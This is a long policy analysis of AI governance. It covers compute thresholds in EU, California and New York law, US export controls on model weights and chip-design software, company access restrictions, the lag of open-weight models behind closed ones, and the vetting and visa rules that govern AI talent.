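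SB 53 lists similar advantages as criteria for its revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two but less well on verification. Leading developers often keep their models' size and training data secret, and estimates near a threshold can fall on the wrong side of it. Under the EU's 30% margin, a company could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

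### How much compute would match a 10^25 model two years later?

The bigger problem is that a fixed number of operations buys a better model each year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. If h is the halving time in months, the compute needed after t months to match a model trained with 10^25 operations is:

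10^25 × 2^(−t/h)

If the compute needed to match the older model halves every eight months, it falls to 1.25 × 10^24 operations after two years. The figure is 3.0 × 10^24 at the slow end of the interval and 3.6 × 10^23 at the fast end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which gives 6.3 × 10^23. On any of these estimates, a developer could match the older model and stay well below the EU's higher threshold.

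These are averages, and progress is probably much less even than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested individual improvements and found that most explained little of the total gain. Much of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helped large models far more than small ones. Both studies cover progress only up to 2023, so they miss most of the recent work on reasoning. They are good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date within a few years, but poor evidence of exactly what a particular small model can do.

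*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The Commission can change the number without a new law but had not committed to doing so.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find the most advanced models, it should rise as developers use more compute. The Act's definition supports this approach, and the Commission says that "high-impact" does not mean a fixed level of capability. But if the aim is to find any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to produce that ability. California's legislators recognised this problem in SB 53, finding that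 models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### What the count leaves out

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A 500-token answer from the Paris model would take 4 × 10^14 operations. If the model first generated 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it would use about 100 times as much computation and often do better on hard mathematics or programming. This extra computation doesn't change the training total, so a customer can pay for a more capable system without changing the model's legal status.

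In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which were generated by the Paris model. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and generating the text takes another 8 × 10^23. The total is about a quarter of the EU's higher threshold. The guidelines count both amounts, except that they exclude the operations for generating text if the text is publicly available. They also leave out the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the Paris model, even though much of the small model's ability comes from that training.

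The first version of New York's law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment removed that provision, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because 6ND counts only the text a model trains on. If the Paris model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and its developers train it on the best tenth, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^24 operations for that training but misses the 4 × 10^24 used to write the attempts. The EU's guidelines tell companies to include discarded attempts, so a careful developer would still report the right total. But even the right total could mislead a regulator, because a modest amount of reinforcement learning can improve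 a model's reasoning more than the same amount of ordinary training.

### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Some people would regulate developers by their size or spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating mainly the company rather than the model. A company's accounts already show its revenue, and large companies can afford lawyers and safety staff. A large company would also remain regulated if better algorithms let it train models with less compute. California and New York partly follow this approach with their $500 million revenue tier.

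But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it had any customers, and it would avoid the states' most demanding duties. A spending threshold would cover that company, but which models it covered would depend on the price of chips. New York's original law covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. If an H100 runs at half its peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At a rental price below about $1.78 an hour, that would cost less than $100 million, and the law would not have covered the model even though it was just as capable.

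Others would regulate models by what they can do instead of using these substitutes. A capability threshold could cover any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, whether the ability came from more compute, better algorithms or distillation. This approach fits the purpose of the law best, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A regulator would either have to test thousands of harmless models or trust developers to say which ones need testing. Developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly, and a model might do worse in a test than it would for a skilled user. The European Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first.

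*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) takes a position between these, using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The EU's system already works roughly like this. Its legal test for systemic risk is capability, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to meet it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. SB 53 gives regulators no such power, so its rules don't cover a model below 10^26 FLOP even if it proves dangerous.

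A compute threshold does most harm when it misses a dangerous model, because nobody then has a duty to look more closely. Better algorithms and distillation make such misses more likely each year, but lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless models. The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 partly addresses this, because providers of models above it must keep documentation that the AI Office can request. This requires little work from providers and lets officials learn about a capable model before they decide whether to designate it. Open-source providers below 10^25 are exempt, but anyone, including the AI Office, can download and test their models.

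## How models and chip-design software are controlled

Regulators can easily test a model that anyone can download, but they have almost no way to restrict who gets it. Even closed models are harder to control than the chips used to train them. The Paris company's model has 400 billion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. Training it would take thousands of chips nearly three months, but copying it over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 11 minutes and costs almost nothing. The copy can cross a border without passing through customs, and the company may never notice a theft because it still has the original.

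Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, American export rules generally don't apply to unclassified software or technology that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on an open website or handing out a paper at a public conference is enough. The regulation makes two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Officials could in principle add a similar exception for dangerous AI models, but they haven't, and it would do little about copies already in circulation.

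### Weights, access, know-how and design tools

A government can control AI software by restricting a model's weights, online access to the model, the source code and know-how behind it, or the tools engineers use to design chips. The choice matters a lot to, say, a company in Shanghai that wants to use the Paris model. If it gets the weights, it can run the model on its own chips, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can cut it off. With an online account, it can only send questions and read the answers until the Paris company closes the account, though it might use the answers for distillation. Source code and know-how would help it build a similar model, but it would still need the chips and data to train one. Chip-design tools would help it design its own chips but wouldn't give it a model.

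American officials have worried most about model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that the code and architecture of advanced models are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer. Producing new weights, however, takes thousands of advanced chips and several months.

Export law has long treated downloading a model's weights differently from using the model remotely. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the bureau has traditionally held that a company exports software if it lets people abroad download it, but not if they only use it on an American server and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. By that reasoning, someone in Shanghai who asks an American model a question has not received an export. The November 2026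 rule on remote access limits such access only when a data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s.

### The export category for model weights

The 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the Biden administration's attempt to control weights directly. It created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse unless the destination was among 18 close partners, such as France, Japan and Taiwan. Organisations based in those places could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The bureau was this strict because a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep using the model, and nobody could easily stop it from passing on copies.

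The category also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips. The Paris model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, was too small to be covered. But if the company had used its rented chips in Norway to train a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations, American law would have applied to the new weights. The company could have sent them to the hospital in Lyon without a licence if the hospital kept them secure. A hospital in Warsaw would have needed a licence and probably would not have got one, because Poland was not on the list. It could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule did not newly restrict online access.

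The bureau also issued a new warning to American cloud companies about customers that are US subsidiaries of foreign firms, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Such a subsidiary could have a model trained in the United States, receive the weights there and send them to its parent.

The rule exempted open-weight models, partly because the bureau does not normally control published material. The bureau also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". For example, independent researchers could study the models' safety, and small companies had used them to build some of the best translation software. A company could also train an open model further, up to a limit of at least 2 × 10^25 operations, without bringing it under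 the rule.

Under the exemption, a closed model needed no licence if it was less capable than the best published model, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. A Chinese company could have freed an American closed model from export control by publishing a better one. Open models now trail closed ones by only a few months, so export control would probably have covered each new closed model for less than a year.

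Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested. The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine the legal status of the announcement.

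A replacement took much longer than expected. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent one to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the old rule and removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

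American export law no longer has a category specifically for model weights, though it still restricts them in some cases. General bans on dealing with sanctioned countries and blacklisted organisations can cover unpublished weights, and licences for H200 chips limit what Chinese cloud providers may do with models trained on them. Officials can also act against particular models, as they did in the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models. Nobody enforced the former category, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. It might have improved security at foreign data centres, but licensing alone does not prevent theft.

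### Chip-design software as a bargaining tool

An H100 chip contains 80 billion transistors, far too many to arrange by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. It turns a description of what a chip should do into a detailed layout and checks that a factory can make it. Chinese chip designers depend mostly on three foreign suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which had more than 70% of China's EDA market in 2025, according to a Chinese state media figure cited in InnovationAus' *US lifts chip design software curbs on China*.

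The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted some software for designing advanced AI chips in December 2024. In late May 2025 it went further and told all three suppliers they needed a licence to sell EDA software to anyone in China. It used "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement only on the company that receives them. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that such letters had traditionally named particular buyers. This time the Bureau treated the whole country as an unacceptable risk, on the grounds that the software might reach the Chinese military.

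Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial forecasts on 29 May, the day its letter arrived. It earned about 16% of its revenue in China, and Cadence earned about 12%, according to The Edge Singapore. The letters stopped updates, patches and other services for customers in China, but did not affect software already installed there. A Chinese company could finish a chip it was working on, but would probably have had more and more trouble as factories introduced new manufacturing processes that its old tools did not support.

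The restrictions lasted less than six weeks. Synopsys announced that the bureau withdrew them on 2 July, and *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) confirmed a day later that Siemens had restored full access. The reason was a trade deal with China. In April China had suspended exports of rare earths, which carmakers and chipmakers need, in retaliation for American tariffs. Washington responded by restricting several products, including EDA software, ethane and jet engines. A person familiar with the American discussions told Reuters that the United States had "escalated to de-escalate". Washington began to lift the restrictions once Beijing agreed to review export applications.

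The episode shows that a government can use software to put pressure on a hardware industry very quickly. The bureau needed only a few letters, and suppliers could restore access within days. The effect of the pressure is harder to judge, because Washington restricted several products at once and China had its own reasons to want a deal. The bureau cited a military risk in its letters but withdrew them without any sign that this risk had changed, which makes it harder to present later controls as purely a matter of security. Chinese chip designers also learned that they could lose their tools at short notice, which gives them a stronger reason to buy Chinese ones.

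Ordinary enforcement is much slower. In a settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security, Cadence admitted to 56 violations committed between 2015 and 2020. It had sold design tools and technology worth about $45 million to a Chinese military university that was buying under another name. Investigators can look for a commercial supplier's invoices and customer records, but someone who copies a model's weights may leave no such records. Suppliers of other software that chips depend on, such as Nvidia's CUDA, have similar influence over their customers.

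### How companies control their own models

Companies that keep their weights closed decide who can use their models, and some of their rules are stricter than export law. OpenAI began blocking access from China to its API in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies anywhere that were majority-owned by companies from China or other unsupported regions. Under the bureau's traditional view that using software remotely is not an export, neither company had to impose these restrictions.

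Customers can evade a regional block by disguising their location or buying through a reseller, so some companies also check identities. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring some organisations to provide a person's government-issued ID before using its more advanced models. These checks make it harder for a banned customer to open a new account, but they can't show whether the person is acting for somebody else.

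Usage terms prohibit customers from using a model for certain purposes, such as developing weapons. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for violations and close accounts. Once it has published the weights, others can run the model on their own computers, where the company cannot monitor them or cut off their access. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 researchers linked to China's army described a military chatbot they had built from a Llama model. Meta could object but had no practical way to stop them.

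Some developers release a model in stages so they can look for problems before everyone has it. OpenAI published a small version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 and the full version in November, after nine months watching for misuse. A company with a closed model can start with a few trusted testers and withdraw access if something goes wrong, but a company releasing open weights can only delay each stage, because it can't recall weights it has already published.

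All these rules fail if somebody steals the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Companies have since tightened security for their most capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic announced measures that included requiring two people to approve sensitive access and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Because weights are large, a speed limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. Copying the Paris model over a connection limited to ten megabits per second would take more than a week.

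Customers and governments can't rely on these rules in the long run, because a company can change its rules when competitors change theirs. A few are now legally binding. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights.

### The distance between open and closed models

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* lists results for narrower skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and computer defence skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another cyber estimate from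 a British government institute. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives figures for individual models.

| Date | What the researchers compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
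| August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Scores of individual models | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon's Ergo) | Raschka |

Mozilla found that the length of task a closed model can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as open models can.

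The estimates roughly agree that open models are three to seven months behind, but they don't show that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's general figure was slightly larger in May 2026 than in October 2025. The gap also seems wider in cyber skills than in general ability, which supports the warning in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) that a single number hides which abilities open models have. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the leading companies' best models may be further ahead.

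### Should governments restrict open weights?

People who want restrictions point out that publication is irreversible and that users can remove an open model's safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. If a customer did this through an online service, the provider could close the account and train the model to refuse. Z.ai has no such control over copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

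Opponents reply that criminals misuse closed models too, and that open models also help defenders, who can use them to examine their own code without sending it to another company. They argue that officials should count only the additional harm an open model makes possible. This test is reasonable but doesn't always favour publication. Closed models reached GLM-5.3's level of cyber skill six or seven months earlier, so skilled attackers may already have had similar help. The additional harm from the open release depends on how well the closed models' safeguards had worked, which nobody has measured reliably.

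Restrictions would also hurt people who use models for harmless purposes. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a model on a phone to diagnose cassava disease. Supporters of restrictions can fairly reply that banning only the most capable models would spare both projects, but such a ban would still affect businesses that want a powerful model they can modify and that no supplier can withdraw. Those businesses would also lose a cheaper option. Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower.

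An American ban would face legal problems too. Congress or the bureau would have to change the exemption for published software, and courts might object. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. It is unclear whether this protection extends to model weights, because people can read source code but can understand almost nothing from billions of learned numbers. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

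Some people favour restricting open models mainly to keep American technology from China, an argument that was stronger when American companies published the best ones. Chinese companies now publish many of the leading open models. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. A US ban on open models would leave the Chinese ones online and remove some of their American competitors.

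A mandatory delay would be a milder measure. A developer could offer a model through an online service first and publish the weights only after outside experts had tested it and software companies had fixed the flaws the model could find in their products. This would be most useful for a model well ahead of every open one. But a delay in one country helps only until a developer elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally good model. Delaying Amazon's Ergo this month would have achieved very little, because anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is closer to the frontier.

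## How skilled people are attracted, restricted and vetted

Even when a company publishes a model's weights, its engineers have unpublished knowledge, such as which training methods failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. They take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, so governments compete for AI engineers and restrict what some of them may see and whom they may help.

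Governments also need such people on their own staff, to read licence applications and examine test results.

### Where researchers come from and where they work

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a CSET estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share who are foreign nationals is smaller, because the estimate includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

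The best-known figures on the movement of AI researchers between countries come from MacroPolo, a former think tank in Chicago. It recorded where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, took their first degrees and where they worked. It used the country of the first degree as a rough proxy for nationality.

| Share of authors who | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
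| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |

Just Security, also crediting MacroPolo, reports that 38% of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degrees in China, and that 72% of China-educated researchers work at US institutions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. If nearly everyone working in China in 2022 had also studied there, about 28 of every 47 China-educated authors had stayed, which leaves at most 40% working in all other countries combined. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 38% of top researchers working in America were China-educated, so the article may have confused two measures.

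Most Chinese researchers who have moved to the United States stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. China's growing share therefore seems to come mainly from people who never left. All these counts rely on published papers, so they miss engineers at companies that keep their work secret.

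### When showing someone a design counts as an export

Suppose a California lab that designs AI chips hires a Chinese citizen on an H-1B, the main US work visa for graduates in specialist jobs. Export law restricts what her colleagues may show her, but it does not forbid the lab from hiring her.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) apply the deemed-export rule to controlled technology and source code, but not to object code, the compiled program that a computer runs. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A colleague can release technology by explaining a design in a meeting or leaving the design open on a screen.

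The lab first works out which of its technology falls under government controls. Anything already published is exempt, and so is "fundamental research", meaning research that scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. These exemptions cover much university work on AI but very little of what a company keeps to itself.

The lab then checks the engineer's legal status. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees or people with asylum. For everyone else, the "export" normally counts as going to the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, whom the bureau treats as British. Likewise, a Chinese-born engineer who has since become Canadian counts as Canadian.

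The lab needs a licence to share the chip design with the engineer only if it would need one to send the design to her country. If the design is in a category that needs a licence for China, the lab has to address this before she starts work, because the H-1B petition requires the employer to state either that she needs no export licence or that the lab will keep controlled technology from her until it has one. Upadhyay (2026) warns employers in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* not to treat this statement as a routine checkbox. Civil fines can exceed $374,000 per violation, and wilful violations can lead to 20 years in prison.

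Each licence application covers one person. The lab submits her passport, visa and work permit, a letter describing exactly what she will see and do, and a résumé listing every degree, job, publication and period of military service, with an explanation of any gaps. The bureau's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users and if the lab accepts the conditions. One standard condition is a yearly report on her visa and employment. If she gets a green card, she no longer needs the licence and the reports stop.

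These tests can give odd results. The FAQs describe an Indian engineer who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign organisations, and spent three years there. An American company can hire him and share anything that it could send to India without a licence. If he is only on sabbatical from the organisation, the company needs a licence to share even uncontrolled proprietary technology, because the bureau treats this as sharing it with his employer. That distinction reflects a real risk. The green-card exemption is harder to defend on security grounds, since getting a green card doesn't change a person's loyalties or relatives. It makes more sense as a promise to immigrants that they will eventually work on the same terms as citizens.

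### Technology control plans

The application must also include a technology control plan, which describes in writing how the lab keeps controlled information from people not licensed to see it. The bureau looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Defence contractors and chipmakers have used such plans for decades. Under a typical plan, a lab might keep one project's files on a separate server and admit only named staff to the project's workroom.

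AI companies can't protect all controlled information by locking a server, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. If an employee tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a chemical weapon, and the model gives a good answer, the company may have released controlled technology to that employee. Just Security recommends that labs log what employees ask internal models and what the models reply, since a record of opened files would miss these exchanges.

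It also suggests three levels of vetting:

- Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of government blacklists.
- People who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or hacking would face a review of their travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries.
- The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would go through something close to a government security clearance, with checks that continue after hiring.

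California law hinders the stricter checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must generally disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 includes vetting in the help that security agencies may offer AI companies. The government could then keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation, though the candidate would have little chance to correct a mistake.

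### Vetting by role or excluding by nationality

Just Security reports that members of the Trump administration raised the idea of keeping foreign employees away from the most advanced models altogether before companies objected, and an export order on two Anthropic models briefly had this effect at that company in June 2026.

There is a serious case for exclusion, at least for Chinese citizens. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support intelligence work, and officials can pressure relatives who still live in China, so an honest employee with a clean record might later become a risk. Checking nationality is also quicker than reviewing someone's contacts, and a review can miss whatever the person hides.

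The case of Linwei Ding shows how a hiring check can miss later theft. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and software. A ban on Chinese engineers would have stopped him, but a background check when Google hired him in 2019 probably wouldn't have, because prosecutors dated his thefts and his secret work for Chinese companies to 2022 and 2023. Tighter limits on what he could copy might have worked. He pasted material into a note-taking program, saved it as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, and nobody noticed for months.

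A ban on Chinese nationals would also have removed every innocent Chinese engineer at Google, and it would not have stopped an American who wanted to sell the same files. Many of the people removed would probably go to work for competitors, including Chinese ones. Nationality is therefore a poor test for most jobs. Vetting by role does less harm and also covers citizens, but the evidence for it comes mostly from experience in other industries, and nobody has measured how many leaks it prevents at AI companies.

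Some restrictions based on nationality have to remain. Exemptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exemption covers Chinese citizens. Under separate rules for military technology, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences to share it with Chinese citizens. A lab cannot always tell in advance which set of rules a model's answer will fall under, so Just Security accepts that labs may have to keep Chinese employees out of some weapons-related tests. This also excludes people by nationality, but only from a few tasks rather than the whole job.

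### Americans who help Chinese chipmakers

The deemed-export rule controls what foreigners may learn in America. Under a separate rule, in force since October 2022, US citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, and anyone inside the United States, need a licence to support the production of advanced chips at Chinese factories. This rule applies even if the work involves no American product, so it covers an American engineer who repairs a Dutch machine in Shanghai.

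Within a week, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese factories. The Wall Street Journal found 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. These executives had to consider whether to resign, change their duties or give up their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, became a Chinese citizen again.

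In 2023 the bureau exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. An American at ASML could then return to China, subject to the other export rules. The restriction therefore falls mainly on people who work directly for Chinese companies, which fits its purpose better.

Once an engineer has a green card, she can see controlled technology in California without a licence, but she now needs one to help an advanced chip factory in China. The restriction on helping Chinese industry applies mostly to chips. An American can generally join a Chinese company to train commercial language models without a licence, as long as she brings no controlled technology with her.

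This kind of rule works best when China lacks the relevant skill. Withdrawing experienced engineers can delay a factory for months, but the colleagues they trained are still there.

### The $100,000 visa fee

US immigration policy now makes it harder to attract talent. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. Most employers with more than 25 full-time staff pay $3,595 in filing fees when they apply under the annual quota, according to the Institute for Progress. In October the immigration service said the new fee applied only to workers outside the country, so students already in America could still move to an H-1B without it.

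The government is not currently collecting the $100,000 H-1B fee. The American Institute of Physics' *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide updated in late November 2026, gives the legal history. A court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as an unlawful tax, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling. Trump nevertheless extended the fee on 18 September for another year. IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026) reports that a judge in California then blocked enforcement of both the original order and the extension, because agencies had not asked for public comment first.

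The administration is trying another legal route. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a charge of $103,265 for every petition under the annual quota of 85,000 visas, and justifies it as a way to fund the immigration system.

The two fees would affect AI researchers differently. If a Chinese student finishes a doctorate at Stanford and joins a nearby start-up, the start-up pays nothing extra under the 2025 order but would pay $103,265 under the proposal. If a university hired a researcher directly from Beijing, it would pay the 2025 fee but not the proposed one, because universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the quota.

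Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee* (2026) estimates that the first fee would apply to about 60% of entries in the annual visa lottery, and to 71% of those for Indian citizens. It would apply to only 16% of entries for Chinese citizens and 6.5% of those for former students on the F-1 visa, because most people in these two groups are already in the country. The fee therefore falls mostly on Indian technology workers with bachelor's degrees and largely misses the researchers whom American AI laboratories recruit from American universities.

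### What the fee has done so far

By March 2026 only 70 employers had paid the fee, according to the International Bar Association's *The H-1B cap season in 2026*. *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), from the National Immigration Forum, which opposes the fee, cites government statistics showing that US consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than a year earlier. The American Bazaar mentions a court filing that puts the drop in petitions for workers abroad at 87%.

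Entries in the spring lottery also fell, from 343,981 to 211,600 (38.5%), according to combined figures from the Center for Immigration Studies' *$100K H-1B Entry Fee Did Not Reduce H-1B Visas* and SHRM, an association of personnel managers. Penn Wharton's model estimates that employers would pay the fee for 30% to 56% of the workers subject to it, which implies 27% to 42% fewer entries. The actual drop is within that range, but this is only a rough check on whether the fee could explain it, because the model does not try to forecast the number of entries. Bloomberg Government's *Workers' H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* notes that a weaker job market and other policy changes probably contributed.

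The lottery changed at the same time. Each entry used to have the same chance, but a worker whose offered wage is in the highest of four official bands now gets four chances, while one in the lowest band gets one. Because the fee and the weighting changed together, it is hard to say how much the fee affected who was selected. Among those selected, the share with advanced American degrees rose from 57% to 71.5%. Penn Wharton attributes most of the expected rise in selected workers' pay to the weighting, and estimates that the fee and the weighting together could raise the share with doctorates from 5.7% to as much as 9.5%.

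The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, points out that the number of quota visas did not fall. There were still about 2.5 lottery entries for each visa, down from four, so candidates already in America took the places of those abroad. This is a good answer to the claim that the $100,000 fee reduced skilled immigration overall, but it doesn't apply to universities, which hire outside the quota. If a university decided not to pay the fee for a researcher in Beijing, the place did not go to another candidate through the lottery.

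Small companies have the most to lose from either fee. *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee could choke off startups' access to AI talent* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some companies already offer top AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, so the fee is trivial to them. A start-up with a few months of cash may have to give up the hire. Nolan also cites research by Britta Glennon, who found that US multinationals hired an average of 0.4 people abroad for each H-1B visa they failed to get, and the most international companies hired 0.9. Canada, India and China gained the most. These engineers may still work for an American company, but they live outside the United States and may later work for local competitors.

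Restrictions on students could matter more for AI than the original fee. In August 2026 the government tightened the rules on internships during a degree, and Harvard and MIT paused some approvals. The government is also considering a fee, reportedly about $100,000, for the permits that let foreign graduates work for up to three years after a science or engineering degree. About three quarters of foreign students who earn American doctorates in science and engineering are still in the country five years later, according to the National Immigration Forum. Many of them use these permits to get their first job.

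### Recruitment and travel limits in China

China has tried for years to bring researchers home. Its Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered money and laboratory space to scientists abroad. After American investigations made the programme notorious, officials stopped publicising it and recruited through less public ones. One of these, Qiming, focuses on sensitive fields such as chips. Reuters reported in 2023 that it offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Just Security notes that the Chinese government has also approached leading researchers who have no ties to China.

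In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without a job offer. It came into force less than two weeks after the American fee, although China had announced it before the fee. Language is still an obstacle for most foreigners, and China rarely grants permanent residence.

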